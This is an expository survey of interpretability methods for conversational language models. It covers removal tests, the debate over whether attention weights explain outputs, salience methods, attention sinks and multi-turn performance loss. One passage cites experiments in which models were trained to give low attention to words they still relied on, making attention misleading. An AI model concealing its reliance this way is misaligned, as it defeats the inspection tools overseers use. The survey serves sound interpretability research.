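Ordinary next-token training rarely includes masked words, so most current models fail the validity condition for masking. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B to meet this condition. It learns by restoring text in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the words, from none to all. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information here", so a researcher can use it to represent a missing word.

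Steerling-8B, however, scores its input using integrated gradients, with the mask's embedding as the baseline, rather than by swapping words for the mask. The training that Madsen and colleagues describe replaces whole tokens, so it covers the two ends of the path from the mask to the word but not the mixtures in between, although they claim that the path consists of states familiar from training. A plain swap would fit their requirement better.

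Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, ran into a related problem with closed models that return only text. They train a small stand-in model to judge which sentences of a prompt belong with which sentences of a reply. Masked prompts differ from the stand-in's training data, so the researchers occasionally send some to the real model and train the stand-in on the new replies. Their experiments suggest that this step isn't needed on standard benchmarks. The extra training keeps the stand-in close to the real model's behavior on masked prompts, but it can't show whether the real model behaves normally on them.

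The objection about odd input seems much weaker for whole turns than for single words. "I've stopped eating", followed by a blank, is odd text for most models, but a conversation that starts at turn 2 is not, since plenty of transcripts begin in the middle. Odd input also doesn't matter if reliance means only how much the output would change without the turn, because comparing the outputs with and without it measures that change, whatever caused it. The objection matters when a researcher attributes the change to the fact about meat.

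As a control for that step, the researcher can remove an irrelevant turn of similar length in the same way. If deleting a remark about the weather causes a drop of 0.3, a drop of 0.2 for turn 1 means very little, while a drop of 2.6 for both mentions of A's diet is still convincing. Fine-tuning an existing model on masked conversations would address Madsen and colleagues' concern more directly, but the results would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the one people use.

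### Three measures of one model

In *TurnGPT*, an early study of dialogue, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) applied attention, gradients and removal of parts of the conversation to the same model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict when a speaker is about to finish, using eight collections of dialogues that included phone calls, written small talk and requests to automated assistants. They put a special token for the speaker at the start of every turn, so the probability of a speaker token after any word is the probability that the turn ends there.

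In one example, A mentions a meeting in the park the day before, B asks when A will meet the person again, and A says "tomorrow". Given only A's last turn, TurnGPT assigns a very low probability to the turn ending after "tomorrow". The probability is much higher when B's question is included.

| Measure | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Sum the weights on each of the last five turns and scale them to add up to 1 | About 70% on the current turn |
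| Integrated gradients | Average the scores in each of the last five turns, for 1,000 turn endings | Current turn mostly positive, earlier turns more negative |
| Removal | Supply the current turn with four, three, two, one or no earlier turns | Accuracy falls most when no earlier turns remain |

The removal test shows that the earlier turns make the predictions more accurate. The attention result alone might suggest that these turns play a minor part, and the gradients alone might suggest that they do harm. These findings can all be true because they measure different things. Attention gives each turn's share of the weight, but not whether the turn raises or lowers a probability. The gradients concern the probability that a turn ends, and the removal test concerns whether the prediction is right.

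Ekstedt and Skantze suggest that the scores may be negative because earlier turns show that a speaker who could stop is not finished yet. For example, "When will you meet" is a complete question, but after talk of a previous meeting the speaker will probably add "again". Predicting a lower probability of an ending after "meet" would then make the model more accurate by preventing a false alarm.

This is plausible, but Ekstedt and Skantze's gradients can't confirm it. They computed them only at places where a turn ended and the model had given that ending a probability above 0.2. At those places, a negative score marks input that pushed the model away from the right answer. Context prevents false alarms at places where a turn continues, and the sample contains none of those. Running integrated gradients at both kinds of place would be a fairly easy way to test the idea, which they leave for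 future work.

With the earlier turns removed, TurnGPT processes a turn as if it opened the dialogue, and people rarely open a dialogue by saying only "tomorrow". Some of the lost accuracy may come from this mismatch and not from the loss of what the earlier turns said. The size of the loss also varies by model. An LSTM, an older type of network, lost less than TurnGPT overall, and on written small talk it did slightly better with no earlier turns than with one.

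### Shortened histories in real chats

Huang and colleagues (February 2026) applied removal to whole histories. They took 350 real chats between people and AI assistants, each five to ten rounds long, and had GPT-5.2 and three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B) answer every user turn from the second round onwards. GPT-5 then compared each answer, for quality and for staying on topic, with the one the same model gave when it had the full history.

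| What the model saw before the current request | Models comparable on quality | Models comparable on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User turns and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User turns, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous label because it includes cases where the full history did better by a small but statistically significant margin. Still, the models lost strikingly little, given that the summaries and the last exchange were about an eighth as long as the original context. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts and agreed with 74 of them on quality.

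One reason is that many requests in a long chat have little to do with what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the user turns as new, self-contained requests, such as asking how to call one Python function inside another. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, and 33.1% were follow-ups without any, such as "And does George like it too?" For Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, the assistant's earlier replies helped mainly with the follow-ups. The researchers selected the chats by length and by keywords for topics such as coding, business and essays, so the share of self-contained turns could be quite different in other conversations.

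Each model wrote a new answer for each version of the history, so these results show what the models need to answer well rather than what they rely on.

The models sometimes relied heavily on earlier replies that they should have ignored. One user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model introduced a bug by carrying over a UMAP setting from its earlier code, but got the new version right when it couldn't see that code. In another chat, the user asked for a new function to split up a text. The model with the full history mostly rewrote a function from the first turn, while the model with summaries wrote the one the user wanted.

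Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for such cases in 150 chats with GPT-5.2. It flagged 104 of 729 answers, or 14.3%, and at least one answer in 39.3% of the chats. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 stuck to an earlier answer's content or approach despite new instructions. Reused code and repeated false facts were the next most common.

To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the answers. All 96 flagged cases in the three main categories disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can hardly carry over code that is no longer in the conversation. Some of these errors might also have disappeared if the researchers had regenerated the answers with the original history, but they don't report that comparison.

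Accuracy on mathematics problems is a firmer test because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. On 103 school problems that a user reveals piece by piece, replacing the model's earlier attempts with a placeholder partly restored accuracy. On some problems, the model had invented a detail early and kept using it until it reached a wrong answer.

The results also depend on who wrote the earlier replies. In the main experiment, these came from the original chats, so other models had written most of them. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better with the placeholders than with the full text.

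Predicting which requests need the earlier replies is hard. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the full history would do better, using the text of the conversation, its length and the type of request. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.61 out of 1. An average over hundreds of turns can also hide the rare old turn that matters a great deal. Keeping only the last exchange would have done little harm in most of these chats, but it would also delete an early mention of a cat that matters when the user later asks which flowers to buy, because some flowers are poisonous to cats.

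## Deciding whether attention weights count as an explanation

A removal test can show whether one set of attention weights predicts what one model relies on. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights can explain a model's output at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, answered no. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that their experiments didn't prove this, and *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) still describes the question as debated. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers have used the word "explanation" for several different claims they tested.

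### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace mainly studied classifiers built on a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions. It produces a vector *h* for each word, which can include information from the whole text. A single attention layer averages these vectors using its weights *α*, and the model computes its answer from the average:

probability = σ(*θ* · (*α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ))

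Here *θ* is a learned vector, and σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers trained models on seven two-way classification tasks using texts such as film reviews and hospital records. They also used two question-answering datasets and one set of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explains a model's answers, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

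To test agreement, the researchers ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by the effect of deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half for random rankings. Some cells in the table give a range because they calculated τ separately for each answer the model could give.

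| Dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradients, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

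Jain and Wallace admit that a long tail of irrelevant words could lower these figures. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was higher on every dataset except the sentence pairs.

The last column shows results when the BiLSTM is replaced with a network that processes each word separately, so that each word's vector contains information about only that word. Agreement is much higher with this network. The main problem therefore seems to be that the BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer.

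In the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For one scathing film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The probability was the same with weights that emphasised "was". Across the datasets, such alternatives were easy to find for many texts. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

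The formula shows how this can happen. The number that goes into σ equals *α*₁(*θ* · *h*₁) + … + *α*ₙ(*θ* · *h*ₙ). Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the verdict on the film over the whole review, so that *θ* · *h* is −4.6 for every word. Any weights that sum to 1 then give −4.6, which σ converts to a probability of 0.01, so we couldn't tell from the weights which words produced the verdict.

### The reply and its four tests

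Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the finding about weak correlations. They object to the experiments with altered weights, for two reasons.

Their first objection is that Jain and Wallace altered the weights separately from the network that produces them. The attention layer learns together with the rest of the model and computes its weights from the same vectors. Overwriting the weights for one text at a time doesn't show that any trained model would produce the new ones. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer they studied may be unlikely to produce the altered weights.

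They also argue that attention provides *an* explanation, and that there may be others, which wouldn't refute it. For a 179-word film review, a classifier combines 179 numbers into one, so it's unsurprising that many combinations give the same result.

This second objection counts against claims about what the output relied on, but not against claims about where an attention head got its information. Suppose a head takes the information about A's diet from "meat" in turn 1. The model might have given the same reply if the head had attended to "steak" instead. That suggests the output didn't depend on the head's attention to "meat", but it doesn't show that the head took no information from that word.

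Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on the classification tasks. They first forced all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the models. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one set of news articles. They dropped both news datasets, arguing that attention can't explain a model's predictions if the task doesn't require it.

Next, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much this alone changes the weights. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on short film-review sentences (SST). They varied a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

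They also trained an adversary, a complete model that tries to match the original model's predictions with different weights. Its training minimises

loss = difference in predictions − *λ* × difference in attention weights

where a larger *λ* pushes the weights further apart. On IMDB reviews, an adversary's weights differed from the originals by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69, and it classified the reviews as well as the ordinary model did. Trained models can therefore produce very different weights for nearly the same predictions, though the weights usually couldn't differ as much as when Jain and Wallace changed them text by text.

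The last test used the weights in a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this network too. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary BiLSTM | **0.753** | 0.931 | **0.824** | **0.905** |
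| From the adversary | 0.503 | **0.932** | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia dataset.

But the IMDB column also contains evidence for the other side. The adversary that supplied those weights itself scored 0.905 on the reviews, about the same as the ordinary model. Yet a network that processes each word separately did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Presumably the adversary's BiLSTM had moved the useful information into the vectors of other words. The weights correctly described which vectors the adversary averaged, but they would have misled anyone who read them as a list of the review's important words.

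For diabetes, an adversary trained with the same *λ* scored only 0.690, below the model with equal weights, so the model did need to attend to particular words on that task.

### Erasing attended items

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard for attention, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They trained classifiers to assign topics to questions and ratings to reviews, then set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1.

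In models that attend to whole sentences, erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random item. But in 84 to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the model's decision. In just 8 to 12%, erasing the top item changed the decision but erasing the random item did not.

Repetition may account for part of this, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore also erased items one by one from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight.

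In all 16 models whose encoders mix information between words or sentences, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. Jain and Wallace found a similar pattern with a different method, so the mixing of information is a convincing explanation for both results.

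### The case for using salience instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020) pointed out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the goal of most papers in the debate was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that salience methods exist for this purpose. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Researchers had even been judging attention by its agreement with gradients, so they could have used the gradients directly.

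Bastings and Filippova still think attention is worth studying to learn what particular heads do. They also accept that salience methods can be unreliable and that a list of scores for single words is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

Their argument is persuasive about what each method is for, but not about how well it works. In the tests on BERT classifiers described earlier, integrated gradients had almost no correlation with the effects of removing words. Attention can predict removal effects well when AT2 learns how much weight to give each head. A developer therefore has to test both kinds of score on the model in question.

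### Which arguments apply to generative transformers

The early experiments mostly used recurrent classifiers with a single set of attention weights just before the answer. A generative transformer has many attention heads in many layers. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, found only a few studies of models with multiple heads.

The argument about mixing applies to transformers without much change, since Brunner and colleagues found the same kind of mixing in BERT's upper layers.

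Shuffling the attention weights made little difference in recurrent models that classified a single text, but when *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) shuffled them in transformers, performance dropped substantially on classification, question answering and translation. The contrast makes sense because a BiLSTM has already moved information between words before its attention layer, whereas a standard transformer can move it only through attention. The drop shows that the weights matter as a whole, but not that the token with the highest weight matters most.

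Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can give the same output. *Beyond Correlation* (2026) proves a kind of converse, that two networks can have identical attention weights and respond differently when a token changes. The proof sets all queries and keys to zero, so that both networks spread their attention evenly. Suppose one network's output depends on what it copies from "meat" and the other's doesn't. Replacing the vector for "meat" with zeros changes only the first network's output, although both gave the word the same weight. Weights alone therefore can't determine reliance, though the theorem doesn't show how often they are a poor guide to it in trained models.

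Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altering weights in isolation is stronger for models with several attention layers, because changing a weight in one layer also changes the vectors that later layers use to compute their own weights. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the weights on one step of a model's reasoning to zero, but notes that this only approximates removing the step, since later steps already contain information from it. Some recent models also include linear-attention layers, which have no weights to block, so a token blocked in the other layers may still affect the output (*Jevidence*, 2026).

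Erasing items until the decision changes works badly for text generation, as Serrano and Smith warn, because almost anything can change the next word. Measuring the change in log-probability between two fixed replies avoids this problem.

There is also evidence that training can make attention misleading. Bastings and Filippova cite experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to give little attention to certain words while still relying on them. Bibal and colleagues list BERT among the models in that study. Nobody deliberately trains ordinary chatbots to do this, but the experiments show that a transformer can rely strongly on a word while giving it a low attention weight.

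### Increasing attention in generative models

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, reported a direct test on four generative models. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks work as relays that carry context forward. If so, and if the attention these tokens receive is what makes them useful, giving them more of it should help a model use earlier text. The researchers added a constant *δ* to the scores of these tokens in every head and layer:

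new score = (query · key) / √*d*ₖ + *δ*

With *δ* = 2, the average weight on such tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Dangal and Shakya describe this as redistributing 16 to 24% of attention mass, but the percentages are relative increases at those positions, not shares of total attention.

| Model | Change in performance |
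|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Worse by up to 5.0 points, from only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | Better by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

Behaviour did not change as predicted. OPT-1.3B should have been the best case, because replacing prepositions usually did more damage to it than replacing other words, but even its gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

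Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. As support, they note that inserting commas at likely clause boundaries worked better than inserting random content words. In GPT-2, the commas lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, while the random words lowered it by 0.029. But the commas still did slight harm, and the random words were also inserted at random positions, so the comparison may mostly show that stray words in the middle of a sentence are disruptive.

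Dangal and Shakya also argue that how fast attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their figures don't support this. From 5 to 80 tokens back, attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In a test with four invented names, OPT ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials at 80 tokens, and LLaMA in 58.5%. They call this the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict, but OPT, whose attention fell less, did better. The comparison includes too few models to show whether the fall in attention predicts retrieval.

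The null results are more useful but also limited. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the bias may have had less effect further back. They also applied it to every head at once and only to function tokens. A more informative test for dialogue would be to increase attention to "meat" in turn 1, only in the heads that look up A's diet, and check whether "eat meat" becomes more probable.

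### Comparing scores with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, published in March, tested whether attention and gradient scores pick out better words than chance does. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction survived:

share kept = (score with kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with full text − score with no text)

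They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the highest-scoring tokens beat, so an explanation no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for no text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference. If those two words beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate would be 92%.

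The random baseline matters because deleting most of a text damages almost any prediction, so a large effect alone is weak evidence for an explanation. The table gives the published win rates averaged over the seven models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| English task | Attention | Gradient | Below 50%: attention | Below 50%: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 57% (45–68) | 47% (41–56) | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
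| Long film reviews | 69% (44–95) | 65% (43–91) | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Sentence pairs | 73% (64–86) | 59% (30–97) | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| News topics | 56% (48–71) | 49% (39–61) | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |

Of the 56 settings, 18 did worse than chance, and 14 of those used gradients. In some short reviews, the gradient scores picked "a" near the start and missed the adjectives that expressed the opinion. These results count against the advice to replace attention with salience, although they concern one simple gradient score. Basu and Chakraborty didn't run integrated gradients on their larger models because of the memory it needs.

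The count of 18 probably overstates how many explanations are truly worse than random. Nine of the 18 win rates lie between 45 and 50%. The published confidence intervals for other settings extend up to 5.5 points either side, so these nine may be no different from chance. The other nine are less likely to be due to chance, particularly the 29.5% for GPT-2's gradients on sentence pairs.

The results also change with the method of removal. When the researchers replaced the other tokens with words from different texts instead of deleting them, attention's win rate on sentence pairs fell from 86.4% to 42.6% for Llama 3.2 but stayed at about 77% for Qwen 2.5. The wording of the prompt also matters: across five versions of the same request, attention's win rate for GPT-2 on short reviews ranged from 43% to 73%. A researcher who validates attention on one kind of prompt can't assume it will work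 on another, let alone in a conversation.

*ICE* also found that, on the sentence-pair task, plausible explanations, which highlight the words people would choose, were no more likely to be faithful than others. People had marked the words that justified the right answer for the pairs. Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the highest-scoring tokens overlapped with these words, and correlated the overlap with the win rate in three models. All six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04. The samples of 351 to 493 texts were too small to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong one is very unlikely.

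### What each side's evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for attention as a description of how information moves. By definition, the weights describe how each head mixes vectors, not words or turns. The damage from shuffling shows that transformers need this routing, and Dokme and Heck's experiments show that blocking attention to an early mention can remove its effect on a later query. Jain and Wallace's results don't contradict this description.

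Attention predicts reliance better than chance on average, but it is often wrong in a particular case. The critics have good evidence on this point. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that attention rollout matched the effects of interventions less well than its own method, which combines attention with information about the target. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), the inserted message that drew the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. However, most of these negative results come from weights averaged over heads, and AT2's success suggests that choosing and weighting the heads can recover much of what averaging loses. Attention is a reasonable way to choose which turns to remove first, as long as conclusions about reliance are based on the removal test.

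Neither side has evidence that attention gives a complete explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim it does. Attention weights leave out what each head copies and what the feed-forward networks do with it. Salience scores cover more of the computation, but they also give only one number per word. The scores for "stopped" and "meat" in turn 1 can both be high, but they can't express that "stopped" reverses the meaning of "eating meat".

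## Recognising errors that grow with the length of a conversation

Most experiments on whether attention explains a model's output used texts of a few sentences or paragraphs. A long chat contains thousands of tokens, most of them irrelevant to the current reply. Even if each irrelevant token gets only a tiny score, these scores can add up to far more than the score of the one relevant turn.

### A password hidden in irrelevant text

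Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measured how much salience goes astray in this way. They hid a short secret message in a long stretch of unrelated prose. In one prompt, an essay about a weekend on an island off Maine surrounds a sentence giving "Yin" as the password to an invented place called Hagazin. A system prompt comes first, and a question about the password comes last. After checking that the model answered correctly, the researchers scored every input token with "Yin" as the target and computed

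hit ratio = salience on the system prompt, secret message and question / total salience

A perfect method would score 100%. The main comparison covered six existing methods on LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. These are the hit ratios for Mistral-7B, averaged over different positions of the message:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
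|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 15.5% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to tokens) | 20.2% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimisation | **45.3%** | **27.8%** | **18.9%** | **15.4%** |

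The six existing methods misplaced over half of their salience even in the shortest prompts, and their hit ratios fell steeply once prompts exceeded about 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, every method misplaced more than 90% of it. On LLaMA-2-7B at 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than giving every token the same score.

The hit ratio counts the system prompt as relevant, so a method that put all its salience there would get a perfect score without finding the password.

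### Why shares fall as a conversation grows

The hit ratio is also a share of a fixed total, so it tends to fall as text is added, regardless of the method. Attention weights have the same property because each head's weights sum to 1, so any weight on new turns leaves less for the old ones.

Suppose that a model has ten attention heads. One looks up A's diet in turn 1 of the grill conversation, and the other nine spread their attention widely. A and B then chat about the weather for a while before B replies. A turn's weight is the sum of its exponentials divided by the sum for the whole conversation, which gives these invented weights for turn 1:

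| Conversation | Lookup head | Each of the other nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seven turns | 950 / 1,000 = 0.95 | 4 / 20 = 0.20 | 0.28 |
| With small talk added | 950 / 1,050 = 0.90 | 4 / 80 = 0.05 | 0.14 |

The average halves, although the lookup head still gives turn 1 nearly all of its attention. If the other nine heads matter little for this reply, removing turn 1 might lower the preference for "eat meat" by 2.3 in both conversations. The model's reliance on turn 1 would then be unchanged. A fall in the score without a fall in reliance is called dilution, and it can affect any score that researchers rescale to a fixed total, including salience. The drop in a removal test has no fixed total, so adding turns doesn't automatically lower it.

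A simple correction is to divide a turn's share by the share it would get if every token scored the same. In Zhang and colleagues' results, AT2's hit ratio on Mistral-7B is 2.8 times the equal-score figure at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000. By this measure, AT2 became better at separating relevant from irrelevant text as the prompt grew. Gradient norm's hit ratio is only 1.4 and 1.6 times the equal-score figure, so it separates the two poorly at both lengths, which is a more basic problem than dilution.

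A second experiment in the paper also suggests that a method with a low hit ratio can still rank tokens usefully. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long question-answering prompts and checked whether Qwen3-14B could still answer. With 90% of the tokens deleted, the model's accuracy was 56% using AT2's ranking and 41% using gradient norm, compared with under 4% for a baseline that scores every token equally. The ranking therefore matters more than the share when choosing which turns to test by removal.

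### Attention bias optimisation

Zhang and colleagues developed their own method from a prompt with three contradictory messages, which gave the password as "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model consistently preferred whichever came first. When they added a growing bias to the attention scores of the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model switched its answer.

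Attention bias optimisation (ABO) turns this intervention into a salience method. It adds an adjustable bias *α* to each input token's attention scores, the same in all heads and layers, and searches for the biases that minimise

loss = −log P(target) + *λ* × (σ(*α*₁) + σ(*α*₂) + … + σ(*α*ₙ))

The first term rewards biases that make the target more probable. The second penalises high biases, where σ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1 and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The learned biases are the salience scores. ABO had the highest hit ratio in every setting of the main comparison, and it kept accuracy at 65% after deleting 90% of the tokens in the question-answering test. However, at 10,000 tokens it still misplaced about 85% of its salience.

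ABO's scores don't quite measure reliance, because they depend on what the model would do with different attention. In another experiment, a model misread a problem about dance classes because it overlooked the word "remaining", and adding a bias to that word corrected the answer. A score based on the correct answer could therefore be high for a word that the model had ignored.

The formula also leaves the overall level of the scores undefined. Softmax depends only on differences, so adding the same number to every bias doesn't change the attention weights, but lowering all the biases together reduces the penalty. The values therefore depend partly on where the search starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs and that the search takes a lot of computation because it starts afresh for every example. They haven't yet extended the test to dialogue.

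### Does irrelevant text have no influence?

The test assumes that the unrelated prose has "zero causal influence on the output". This is reasonable if it means that an essay about Maine contains no information about the password, but text can affect an answer without supplying it. Suppose the model gives "Yin" a probability of 0.99 without the essay and 0.90 with it. The answer is correct both times, but the essay lowers the odds from 99:1 to 9:1, a drop of 2.4 in natural-log odds. By the definition of reliance used for removal tests, the essay matters, so a score of zero would be wrong.

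The essay probably has some influence, because it takes attention that could go to the message and its length determines how far the message is from the question. Words that look unimportant can matter too. When Dangal and Shakya replaced all the prepositions in the 60 tokens before a word, OPT-1.3B's probability for that word fell by 0.095 on average, compared with 0.068 when they replaced the same number of random content words. They used encyclopaedia text, where the earlier words belong to the same passage, so an unrelated essay could have a smaller effect.

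Deleting the essay and measuring how much the log-probability of "Yin" changes would test the assumption directly. I doubt the result would support the existing methods. At 10,000 tokens, even AT2 gives the irrelevant text 17 times as much salience as everything else, although the model could hardly guess "Yin" without the secret message.

### Where the misplaced scores go

Dangal and Shakya credit Xiao and colleagues (2023) with discovering the "attention sink", the large share of attention that the first token receives. The usual explanation is that softmax makes every head distribute a full unit of attention, even when no token is useful. The first token is visible from every later position, so heads can always put the excess there.

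The attention sink can easily create a false pattern. In Dangal and Shakya's measurements, LLaMA-3.2-1B's attention fell steadily with distance, then jumped at 100 tokens to 3.7 times its level at five tokens. The token they sampled at that distance was the first one in the context, so they left it out of the analysis. In a dialogue without a system prompt, the first token may belong to turn 1, which then looks important regardless of its content. A quick check is to put a throwaway greeting before turn 1. If most of turn 1's attention moves to the greeting, the sink was responsible.

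Some newer architectures reduce the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned number *b* to each head's softmax:

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*b*) + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

where *s* is a token's attention score. A head can now give almost no weight to any token, so its weights needn't sum to 1. Another remedy is a gate that scales down the head's output after it has averaged the value vectors. The weights still sum to 1 in that design, but a large weight may have almost no effect if the gate is nearly closed.

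*Punctuation and function words.* In the hidden-message test, AT2 gave noticeable scores to words such as "the" and "of" and to the breaks between sentences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that salience scores reflect the structure of attention rather than influence. That may often be true, but a model can also store information about a sentence at its full stop. If replacing the full stops in a turn barely changes the target's probability, their high scores are probably an error.

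Speaker labels and chat markers come with every turn, so their total score grows with the number of turns, and they inflate the scores of short turns most. Suppose each turn has four such tokens scoring 0.010 each, while ordinary words score 0.002. A three-word turn such as "mm-hm, go on" then scores 0.046, of which 0.040 comes from these tokens. A twelve-word turn scores only 0.064, although it has four times as many words. Scoring these tokens separately reveals the problem, and swapping the speakers' names shows whether the model uses the names.

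A high score for the first turn may come from a bias in the method or from how the model uses the turn. In the test with three passwords, the model did favour the first message, so a faithful method should rank it highest. Recent turns may also deserve high scores, just as people use nearby context more than distant context. To tell the two causes apart, the researcher has to move the turn and repeat the removal test. If the score changes with position but the drop caused by removing the turn doesn't, the method is at fault.

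### Do models lose track because attention drifts?

Models often do worse when a user reveals a request over several turns. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the drop in performance on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. They split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower than with the complete request. When the same pieces arrived as a list in a single prompt, the models kept 95.1% of their performance, so rewording the requests as pieces was not the main cause of the drop.

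According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later repeated the test with newer models and found a 33% drop.

Laban and colleagues found much of the damage in very short conversations, which is hard to explain by attention drift alone, the popular idea that models stop following early instructions because they attend to them less and less. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs of the same task was 19 points with the request in one piece, 49 points in two pieces and 71 points in eight. Most tasks also fitted within 8,000 tokens, so these conversations were not especially long.

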